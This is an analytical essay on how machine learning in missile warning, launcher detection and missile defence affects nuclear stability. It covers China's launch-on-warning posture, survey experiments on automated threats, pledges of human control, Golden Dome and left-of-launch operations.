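China is the best available test of the critics' claim, because for decades it kept a small nuclear force and relied on retaliating after an attack. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimates that China probably made progress in 2024 towards early-warning counterstrike, its form of launch on warning. The Pentagon expects Chinese forces to keep refining and practising it for the rest of the decade.

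Both *W* and *L* seem to have fallen. By the Pentagon's figures, a satellite alert can reach a Chinese command centre at about the time American crews would finish their first assessment. The missiles in China's new silos use solid fuel, so they do not need fuelling before launch. The Pentagon also estimates that China's stockpile was in the low 600s through 2024 and expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

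China's government still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Launch on warning is compatible with that promise in principle, since the other side would already have fired. But if China launched on a false alarm, it would be using nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating.

Other Chinese statements are mixed. According to Richter and Tom, a 2020 military textbook treats rapid response and high alert for land-based missiles as prerequisites for developing the nuclear force further. They also cite a Chinese expert who wrote in the newspaper *Global Times* in 2022 that nobody can tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight carries a nuclear warhead, which might force countries to consider using nuclear weapons pre-emptively. That argument is hard to reconcile with a no-first-use promise, though one commentator does not speak for the government. Other Chinese experts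 have warned publicly about false alarms.

The Chinese case supports only part of the critics' argument. China acquired better warning and the ability to launch quickly at around the same time, as the critics would predict. But it had already set out both goals together in its 2015 defence white paper, to help its forces survive an attack. This suggests that Chinese leaders wanted warning satellites because they wanted to launch faster, rather than that good satellites tempted them away from a policy of waiting. Machine learning was not necessary, since infrared satellites, large radars and solid-fuel missiles are enough for launch on warning. It would probably make Chinese leaders more confident in an option they already have.

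The Pentagon hedges most of these judgements with "probably". It does not say whether China's leaders have decided to launch on warning in a war or only want the ability to do so.

### Threats that remove the choice

Leaders might also give up decision time on purpose. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's comparison of nuclear crises to a game of chicken between two drivers. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Similarly, a threat to use nuclear weapons may be easier to believe if a machine will carry it out.

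The closest historical precedent is the Soviet system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once officers switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions using radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read that Russia had invaded NATO member Estonia in 2030. At first, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces and said that Russia's warning systems could detect them, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In a second version, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of such an attack. In one form of this threat, Russia's AI would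 launch automatically if its warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft, while the other form involved no automation. Members of the public read one form, and members of parliament read both in random order.

The table shows the effect of automation, comparing the two explicit threats.

| Respondents | Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Expected chance of accidental nuclear use |
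|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% without automation | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Lower: support for defying it fell by about 9 points | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

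In the first study, the text of the automated threat said that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that line from the later studies because a real system might allow a person to override it. Without that line, the effect on the public's willingness to defy Russia was not statistically significant.

The MPs' answers are the least certain. They thought a nuclear launch about equally likely under both threats but were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine that nobody could bargain with, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters. But a fall of nine percentage points among 117 MPs is only about ten people. On the seven-point scale, the difference was 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.04. That test appears to have been one-sided,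 and a two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05.

Making an explicit nuclear threat had a larger and more consistent effect than automating the threat. In the first study, 35% of the public thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, and 56% thought so after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also hurt Russia by making the public more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons.

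The scenario favoured automation in one respect, because it told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving this to its opponents, and without proof the threat might be no more believable than an ordinary one. The results also come from one country and one imagined war. They still show a possible motive for connecting a warning system directly to a launch system, although Schwartz and Horowitz stress that they do not recommend it. In their scenario, a single false detection of a NATO aircraft would start a nuclear war.

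### Deciding after the attack is proven

Falcone and colleagues want to remove the time pressure from the decision. They support a policy called decide under attack, which James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former head of NORAD, proposed. After a warning, the president could issue an order that forces would carry out later. The president could cancel the order if the warning turned out to be false, but the forces would still retaliate if the attack was real and the president died or lost contact.

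The president could also apply the order to only part of the forces, for example preparing submarines and land-based missiles but keeping bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side. The policy addresses the two worst outcomes, failing to retaliate after a real attack and retaliating after a false alarm. A terrorist group that faked an attack in the warning system would gain less, because the fake would have to last until the warheads were due to explode. Warning crews could report a doubtful signal and then keep checking it.

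Waiting to launch means that missiles still in their silos might be destroyed. Falcone and colleagues argue that this matters less than it did in the 1970s, when fear of a Soviet attack on the silos led to the present policy. They cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survived a first strike. The United States would even have more warheads for each remaining target, because many Russian silos would be empty after the attack. These results depend on assumptions about the accuracy and number of the attacking warheads, but the survival of submarines at sea does not.

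A delayed order would take effect unless someone cancelled it, so a false alarm followed by a breakdown in communications could lead to the launch that the policy is meant to prevent. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake an attack convincingly on several systems and then cut communications. They reply that other means of communication would still work after a false alarm, because no warheads would have destroyed them. This is probably true of an accidental alarm, but less certain if an adversary planned both the false alarm and the breakdown. A safer version would require the president or a successor to confirm the order after the first explosions, but that would weaken the guarantee of retaliation if nobody with the authority survived.

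The policy suits a country with many submarines, because it can wait. China would find it harder to adopt if its leaders doubt that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike. Mobile missiles and quieter submarines might remove that doubt, but better warning software would not.

### Promises of human control

The other policy response is to promise that people, not machines, will decide on nuclear use. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review contained the first detailed official version, a promise to keep "a human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. McGuire recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea odd when he suggested it in 2021, and thinks it got into the review partly because they had more important things to argue about. Britain and France adopted their own versions later in 2022.

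In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House official responsible for arms control, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement. He described it as the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting, shorter and less far-reaching than the American text of 2022. It was still unusual, because the U.S. Department of Defense reports that China has otherwise shown no willingness to advance talks on reducing nuclear risks and suspended arms-control consultations with the United States in April 2024.

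None of these commitments binds a government as a treaty would. The Nuclear Posture Review is a policy document, so a later president can replace it without asking Congress. Congress has endorsed the principle of human action in carrying out nuclear decisions, but it did so in a statement of policy in an annual defence act, which sets no penalties for violating the principle. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, Britain and the United States as having made such commitments, but not Russia, which inherited Perimeter.

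Talks moved faster in late 2026, though they were mostly about AI in general. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, they joined President Putin in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

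Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Such an agreement would cover more than nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weak. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance.

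India told a United Nations disarmament debate in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) also reports that India offered to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal agreement. By early December, 75 states at a review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons had called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons entirely under human control, and warned of the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu.

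*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania centre that Horowitz directs, suggests that agreement may be easier to negotiate on AI in nuclear systems than on other AI or nuclear questions. Other routes to agreement are in poor condition, since New START has expired and the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus.

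### The software before the decision

A promise of human control over launch does not cover the software that shapes the warning. A warning centre might use a program to dismiss most indications, match satellite detections to radar tracks and rate the chance of an attack. If officers passed on its rating and the president ordered a launch, the government would have kept its promise of November 2024, because a person made the decision. But if the program was wrong, the president would have responded to an attack that did not exist. Because attacks are so rare, the program might display a 99.9% chance of attack when the real chance was about one in 1,000.

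The American promise of 2022 goes further because it covers actions that inform the president's decision, which should include the assessment of a warning. But it requires only a human in the loop, and the sergeant in Falcone and colleagues' scenario meets that condition. He has less than two minutes to read the warning and report it, and because the new system no longer lets him see the raw sensor data, he has no evidence on which to overrule the program.

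Governments left warning software outside the narrower promises partly because they want AI there. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong", and wants to reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller also expected AI to enter nuclear systems whatever happened. They judged automated retaliation too dangerous, but thought AI could make communications more reliable at fairly low risk and would probably be stabilising in that role.

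A ban on machine learning in missile warning is unlikely, and it would give up gains in identifying harmless signals. A more useful promise would guarantee warning officers access to each sensor's own data, a minimum time to examine it and the authority to reject the program's assessment. Commanders could also promise not to raise the alert level of nuclear forces based on a program's output alone.

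Other governments could not easily verify such rules, because they will not be allowed to inspect one another's warning software. They could exchange written procedures, as Hayes suggests for warning in general, and use the new US-Chinese channel to report faults. In September, US and Chinese security experts urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network and leaving minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A false attack report from a warning program would be just as urgent. Whether the channel could handle it depends on how the two governments define an incident and whether officials at each end can reach the warning centres within a few minutes.

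## Better sensing as a threat to the other side's forces

Warning software could alarm an opponent even if it never made a mistake. Nuclear forces deter an attack only if some of them would survive it and reach their targets. The methods that pick a missile out of noise can also help an attacker find those forces on the ground for a counterforce strike, which is an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons. They can also help a defender shoot down the missiles that survive.

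### From warning to targeting

A mobile launcher is a heavy lorry that carries a ballistic missile and can hide in a tunnel or a forest. Satellites with synthetic aperture radar can look for it at night and through cloud. Each satellite sends many pulses at the same patch of ground as it flies past, and a computer combines the echoes into a picture as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. Engineers can use a CFAR rule to find bright spots in the picture, and train a neural network to sort them into launchers and ordinary lorries.

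A vehicle's movement also helps. The computer uses an echo's Doppler shift to place it in the picture, so a moving vehicle appears in the wrong place. If the satellite is 700 km away and flies at 7.6 km a second, a launcher approaching it at 10 m a second appears about 920 m from its true position. A program that finds a vehicle's echo beside an empty road can use the distance between them to estimate the vehicle's speed. Combining data from several sensors, as Newman and Mitzel do to find ground vehicles, also works for both jobs.

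Satellites are easier to find because their orbits are predictable. A catalogue that stops a radar crew from mistaking a satellite for a missile also lets an attacker predict where the satellite will be. A prediction that is off by 1 km would probably be accurate enough for a weapon with its own seeker. Interceptors need a precise track and a judgement about which object is the warhead, and the best warning radars now provide both.

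An opponent can see a new radar but not where its data go. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences. A large warning radar might also direct interceptors, so the treaty allowed new warning radars only along the edge of a country, facing outward, where they would be of little use in defending the interior. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Soviet officials said it tracked objects in space, but in 1989 they admitted that it broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. The dispute lasted six years even though satellites showed where the radar stood. Satellites cannot show what software a radar uses, and the treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2002.

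Suppliers of warning systems and interceptors also overlap. SciTec, which works on American warning satellites and radars, is one of the companies developing space-based interceptors, according to Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability*.

### The case that hiding is getting harder

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Countries protect their missiles mainly by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press argued that more accurate weapons can destroy hardened missiles and that better sensors can find hidden ones.

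Machine learning could contribute most by saving time. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher that then drives off at 30 km an hour. If analysts take 45 minutes to find it in the image and a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 km of where it was photographed. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 5 km, covering that circle takes at least 36 warheads. If software finds the launcher in five minutes, the circle's radius shrinks to 10 km and the attacker needs at least four. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which would reduce both numbers. Even instant processing would leave a radius of 7.5 km, because the launcher can keep driving while the missile is in flight.

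The attacker also has to find nearly every launcher. If a country has 50 launchers and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, five survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them is 0.5%. If the chance for each launcher is 99%, the chance of destroying all 50 rises to 61%. These figures assume that the attacker's failures are independent, but if a new kind of camouflage defeated the software, many launchers could survive together.

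Horowitz and colleagues accept that machine learning could in principle help states find and follow mobile missiles and submarines, but point out that a disarming strike needs this information in real time. They think software is more likely to be seen as improving counterforce than to actually improve it. This matters for stability because a government that wrongly believes its launchers are exposed has the same reason to fire early as one whose launchers really are.

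### The case that AI helps the hider too

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that artificial intelligence also strengthens concealment and deception, so commanders will remain uncertain about what they face. A country can test and improve its decoys with the same kind of network that recognises launchers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country with 50 launchers adds 200 decoys. A classifier recognises 90% of the launchers and mistakes 5% of the decoys for launchers, which gives the attacker 55 targets. The country then improves its decoys until the classifier mistakes half of them for launchers. The attacker now has 145 targets and, at four warheads each, needs 580 warheads instead of 220. Both target lists omit five real launchers.

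Lieber and Press's conclusion requires launchers to give off signals that their crews cannot suppress, and an attacker with enough examples to recognise them. Most examples would come from bases, parades and exercises, and crews might behave differently in a war. Geist's argument requires the hider to control much of what the sensors record. The adversarial examples that fooled networks trained on radar recordings of people give it some support, though the researchers altered the recorded data rather than the echoes.

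Coverage matters as much. If satellites pass only occasionally, a missile crew can drive its launcher under trees between passes, and an attacker has to search for it again. Continuous coverage would weaken deception as well as concealment, because analysts could trace vehicles back and see which ones came from a missile base.

The arguments also differ on how fast the hider can respond. Lieber and Press's argument is most convincing for a country with few launchers and few roads, such as North Korea, and least convincing for Russia, which has more of both and submarines as well. Geist assumes that the hider can afford good decoys and keep them up to date. If he is right, an attacker can't be sure of finding every launcher and so has reason to hold back. But the hider may still fear a first strike, because it can't test its decoys against the attacker's secret software.

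Mobile missile launchers have been hard to find and destroy in the past, though the sensors used were much worse than today's. During the 1991 Gulf War, aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, but the US Air Force's survey afterwards found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any. No public test shows how well a modern system would perform against a nuclear power's launchers.

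### When more awareness stops helping

*Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the final report of CSIS's two-year project On the Radar, examines when knowing more about an opponent becomes dangerous. Nearly 150 people took part in the project's eight tabletop exercises, held in 2019, which simulated crises between the United States and either China or North Korea. Players had to choose which sensors to use, and some of the most informative were also the most provocative.

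During the Cold War, better warning seemed to carry little risk. Hersman, Younis and colleagues explain that the early-warning radars stood far outside Soviet territory, detected attacks only after they had begun and offered little help with a first strike. Most also served only the nuclear mission. Newer sensors may enter the other side's territory or serve conventional military operations, and they can provide useful information before anyone has fired.

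Hersman, Younis and colleagues, in *Risk Factors of Situational Awareness Technology and Strategic Stability*, name eight features that make a sensing technology risky.

| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive | It has to enter the other side's territory, airspace or networks | A drone inside its airspace |
| Destructive | It disables or degrades the other side's systems | Satellite jamming |
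| Predictive | It lets a state anticipate an action | A program that finds unusual patterns of behaviour |
| Pre-emptive | It lets a state act before the other side finishes | A sensor that detects mobile missiles leaving their base |
| Action-enabling | It creates new military options | A drone that supplies targeting data in real time |
| Clandestine | It gives an advantage while secret and does harm if revealed | Hidden sensors |
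| Vulnerable | The other side can stop it working | A surveillance aircraft that can be shot down |
| Dual-use | It serves both nuclear and conventional missions | A satellite used for both |

Researchers rated 28 technologies by their main risks. They classed synthetic aperture radar as dual-use and pre-emptive, satellites that follow other satellites as dual-use and clandestine, and AI programs for analysts as predictive and vulnerable. These ratings are the researchers' judgements and don't measure how governments react.

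They describe three routes to escalation. Provocation occurs when one side interprets the other's information gathering as preparation to attack. Entanglement is the danger that Acton described for warning satellites. Information complexity occurs when leaders receive more information than they can interpret or trust. But leaders who avoid provocative sensors may misjudge a crisis for lack of information.

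Whether surveillance is provocative depends on what the other side believes. If North Korea suspected that the United States could find and destroy its mobile missiles, Hersman and colleagues write, it might treat any American surveillance aircraft in its airspace as part of an attack, whatever the crew's orders. A conflict can also start when one side shoots down the other's sensors. Hersman and Stadler (2019) recall in *When Is More Actually Less* that after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump reportedly approved strikes and then called them off. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the incident does not show how leaders would behave towards a country that did.

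### Golden Dome

Missile defence raises the same problem on a larger scale. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, to protect against attacks by major powers as well as smaller states. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a narrower first stage. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), this stage would connect existing systems by 2028 and defend against a rogue state's missiles or a "coercive decapitation" attack, meaning a surprise strike on national leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add directed-energy weapons and new sensors.

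The Space Force also wants interceptors in low orbit that can hit missiles while their engines burn, while they coast through space, or while they glide. Space Systems Command says that space-based tracking and interceptors must be "integrated with Artificial Intelligence", but doesn't say which tasks the AI would do. Hitting a missile while its engines burn leaves only a few minutes to detect it, choose an interceptor and reach it, so some automation seems unavoidable.

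Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system that fully met Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The figures are for different systems, and the Pentagon refused the CBO's requests for briefings that might have narrowed the gap. The CBO put the cost of the orbital interceptors alone at more than $700 billion, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a Romanian account of a Bloomberg report. Guetlein has said he will drop the orbital interceptors if the price is unacceptable.

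Twelve companies won agreements worth up to $3.2 billion in total to develop these interceptors. Guetlein announced in August that all twelve had passed the first milestone, a set of ground tests. In late November, however, CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* said that officials had removed SpaceX and two others from the software contest, and Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly, SciTec's owner, from the group building the technology to fire an interceptor from a spacecraft. The removed companies had reportedly not performed well enough at the same milestone. Perhaps all twelve met a minimum standard and officials then kept the best. Flight tests should begin in 2027.

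Funding is a more immediate obstacle. For 2027 the administration asked for about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome, nearly all of it in a separate bill that could pass the Senate by simple majority. The Senate Appropriations Committee offered $9.4 billion through the regular budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported the Republican-led committee's warning that relying on the separate bill "threatens" the programme's success. By early December the separate bill appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

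Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* reports that the White House has asked Congress to allow $5 billion more for Golden Dome under temporary funding. The programme's deputy director says work is continuing on money from 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and are considering a much smaller defence budget, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defence Budget Faces Democratic Blockade* (2026).

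### Why a weak shield can still worry an opponent

Critics doubt that the shield can work. According to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defences over seven decades without showing that any of them can stop one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. Even a limited strike from a single Russian submarine could involve 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads, along with decoys.

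Russian and Chinese planners may still worry, because they have to consider missile defence combined with a first strike. If the country with 50 mobile launchers, each carrying one single-warhead missile, faces an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, the attacker has a 0.5% chance of escaping retaliation altogether. A defence that stops 80% of the surviving missiles raises that chance to 36%. If all 50 missiles were fired at once, the same defence would let through ten on average. A defence that is nearly useless against a full attack could therefore matter a great deal against what remains after a first strike. The War on the Rocks article lists such a "ragged retaliation" among the smaller attacks that some experts want a limited system to stop. No existing defence has shown that it could stop 80% of missiles in a nuclear war, but that may not reassure planners who have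 to allow for future defences.

In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising, and China's foreign ministry said it would increase the risk of turning space into a battlefield. In 2018 President Putin had already presented a hypersonic glider and other new weapons as a response to the American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. An opponent can also respond to defences by building more missiles or decoys, which can set off an arms race.

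Trump, Xi and Putin said nothing specific about missile defence in their Shenzhen declaration of November 2026. Prokhor Tebin (2026), an analyst who does not speak for the Russian government, complains in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* (*Лукавость формулы Горбачева—Рейгана*) that they left out commitments attached to earlier versions of the Gorbachev–Reagan formula. In 1985 the American and Soviet leaders also promised not to seek military superiority, and in 2022 five nuclear powers said they would prevent an arms race. Tebin argues that the United States has since in effect started one in space.

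American officials reply that the shield is defensive. Space Systems Command justifies the interceptors by citing the threat of missile attack, which Trump's order calls the most catastrophic one facing the country. A modest shield would arguably also make crises safer. A president who expected it to stop one stray missile could wait instead of retaliating, and leaders who expected to survive a surprise strike would feel less pressure to launch on warning. But the shield would give the same protection to a government that struck first, and an opponent cannot verify that it never will. The Congressional Research Service raised the question of how Russia and China might respond in a November paper for lawmakers, according to *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, a report in El Cronista.

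### Stopping missiles before launch

"Left of launch" means acting against a missile before it fires. The name comes from a timeline that runs from left to right. Such action can include bombing the launcher, sabotaging the missile's parts or attacking its computers. There is much better evidence that the US military has pursued this idea than that it uses AI to do so.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* quotes a 2014 memo in which the heads of the US Army and Navy asked for a missile-defence strategy that included "'left-of-launch' and other non-kinetic means of defense". The 2019 US missile-defence review also counted attacks on an opponent's missile forces as missile defence, along with interceptors and measures such as hardening and dispersal. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected at the time that this amounted to a first-strike capability.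 Neither document, as quoted, mentions machine learning.

The magazine also says that such methods worked against North Korean missile tests under President Obama, but it gives no evidence, and new missiles often fail without interference. It links the policy to Rhombus Power, a company that sells AI forecasts to the US military, based on a 2024 trade report that Rhombus tracks North Korean launches for an unnamed government client. The magazine presents no document showing that anyone has used the company's forecasts to disrupt launches.

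Rhombus's software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78%, were right. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the software predicted. Someone who predicted every morning that North Korea would not fire a missile that day would also be right most of the time. However, the company says it helped to calm a clash between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases was not a nuclear escalation, although it could have been mistaken for one.

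Predicting launches is dangerous because preparations for a test can look like preparations for an attack. Suppose a country prepares 30 test launches a year and one real attack in a century. If a program predicted every launch, 3,000 of the 3,001 launches it predicted would be tests. The missile's flight path would show whether it was a test or an attack, but only after launch. In a crisis, a government might also move its launchers out of their bases to protect them, and the other side's software could classify this as preparation to fire. John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has called widespread, continuous AI monitoring of other states' nuclear forces an especially destabilising scenario.

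### Which uses carry the most risk

Machine learning threatens an opponent's forces most when it is used to locate unfired weapons precisely enough to attack them. On that basis, its uses rank roughly as follows.

| Use of machine learning | What the user learns | Threat to the other side's forces |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering noise in a warning radar | Whether something is already in flight | Little |
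| Recognising glints, aurora and falling debris | Why an alarm is probably false | Little |
| Cataloguing satellites and detecting manoeuvres | Where satellites are and will be | Little for missiles, more for satellites |
| Telling warheads from decoys | Which objects to intercept | Moderate, and greater with more interceptors |
| Predicting launches | When a missile may be about to fire | High if leaders would act on the prediction |
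| Finding and following mobile launchers or submarines | Where the weapons are | Highest |

A noise filter that lets a warning radar follow fainter objects can also give interceptors better tracks, and Russian planners will probably assume that it does. The risk is small compared with that of software for finding launchers, because a ground radar in Alaska or Greenland cannot detect a missile still on its launcher in Siberia.
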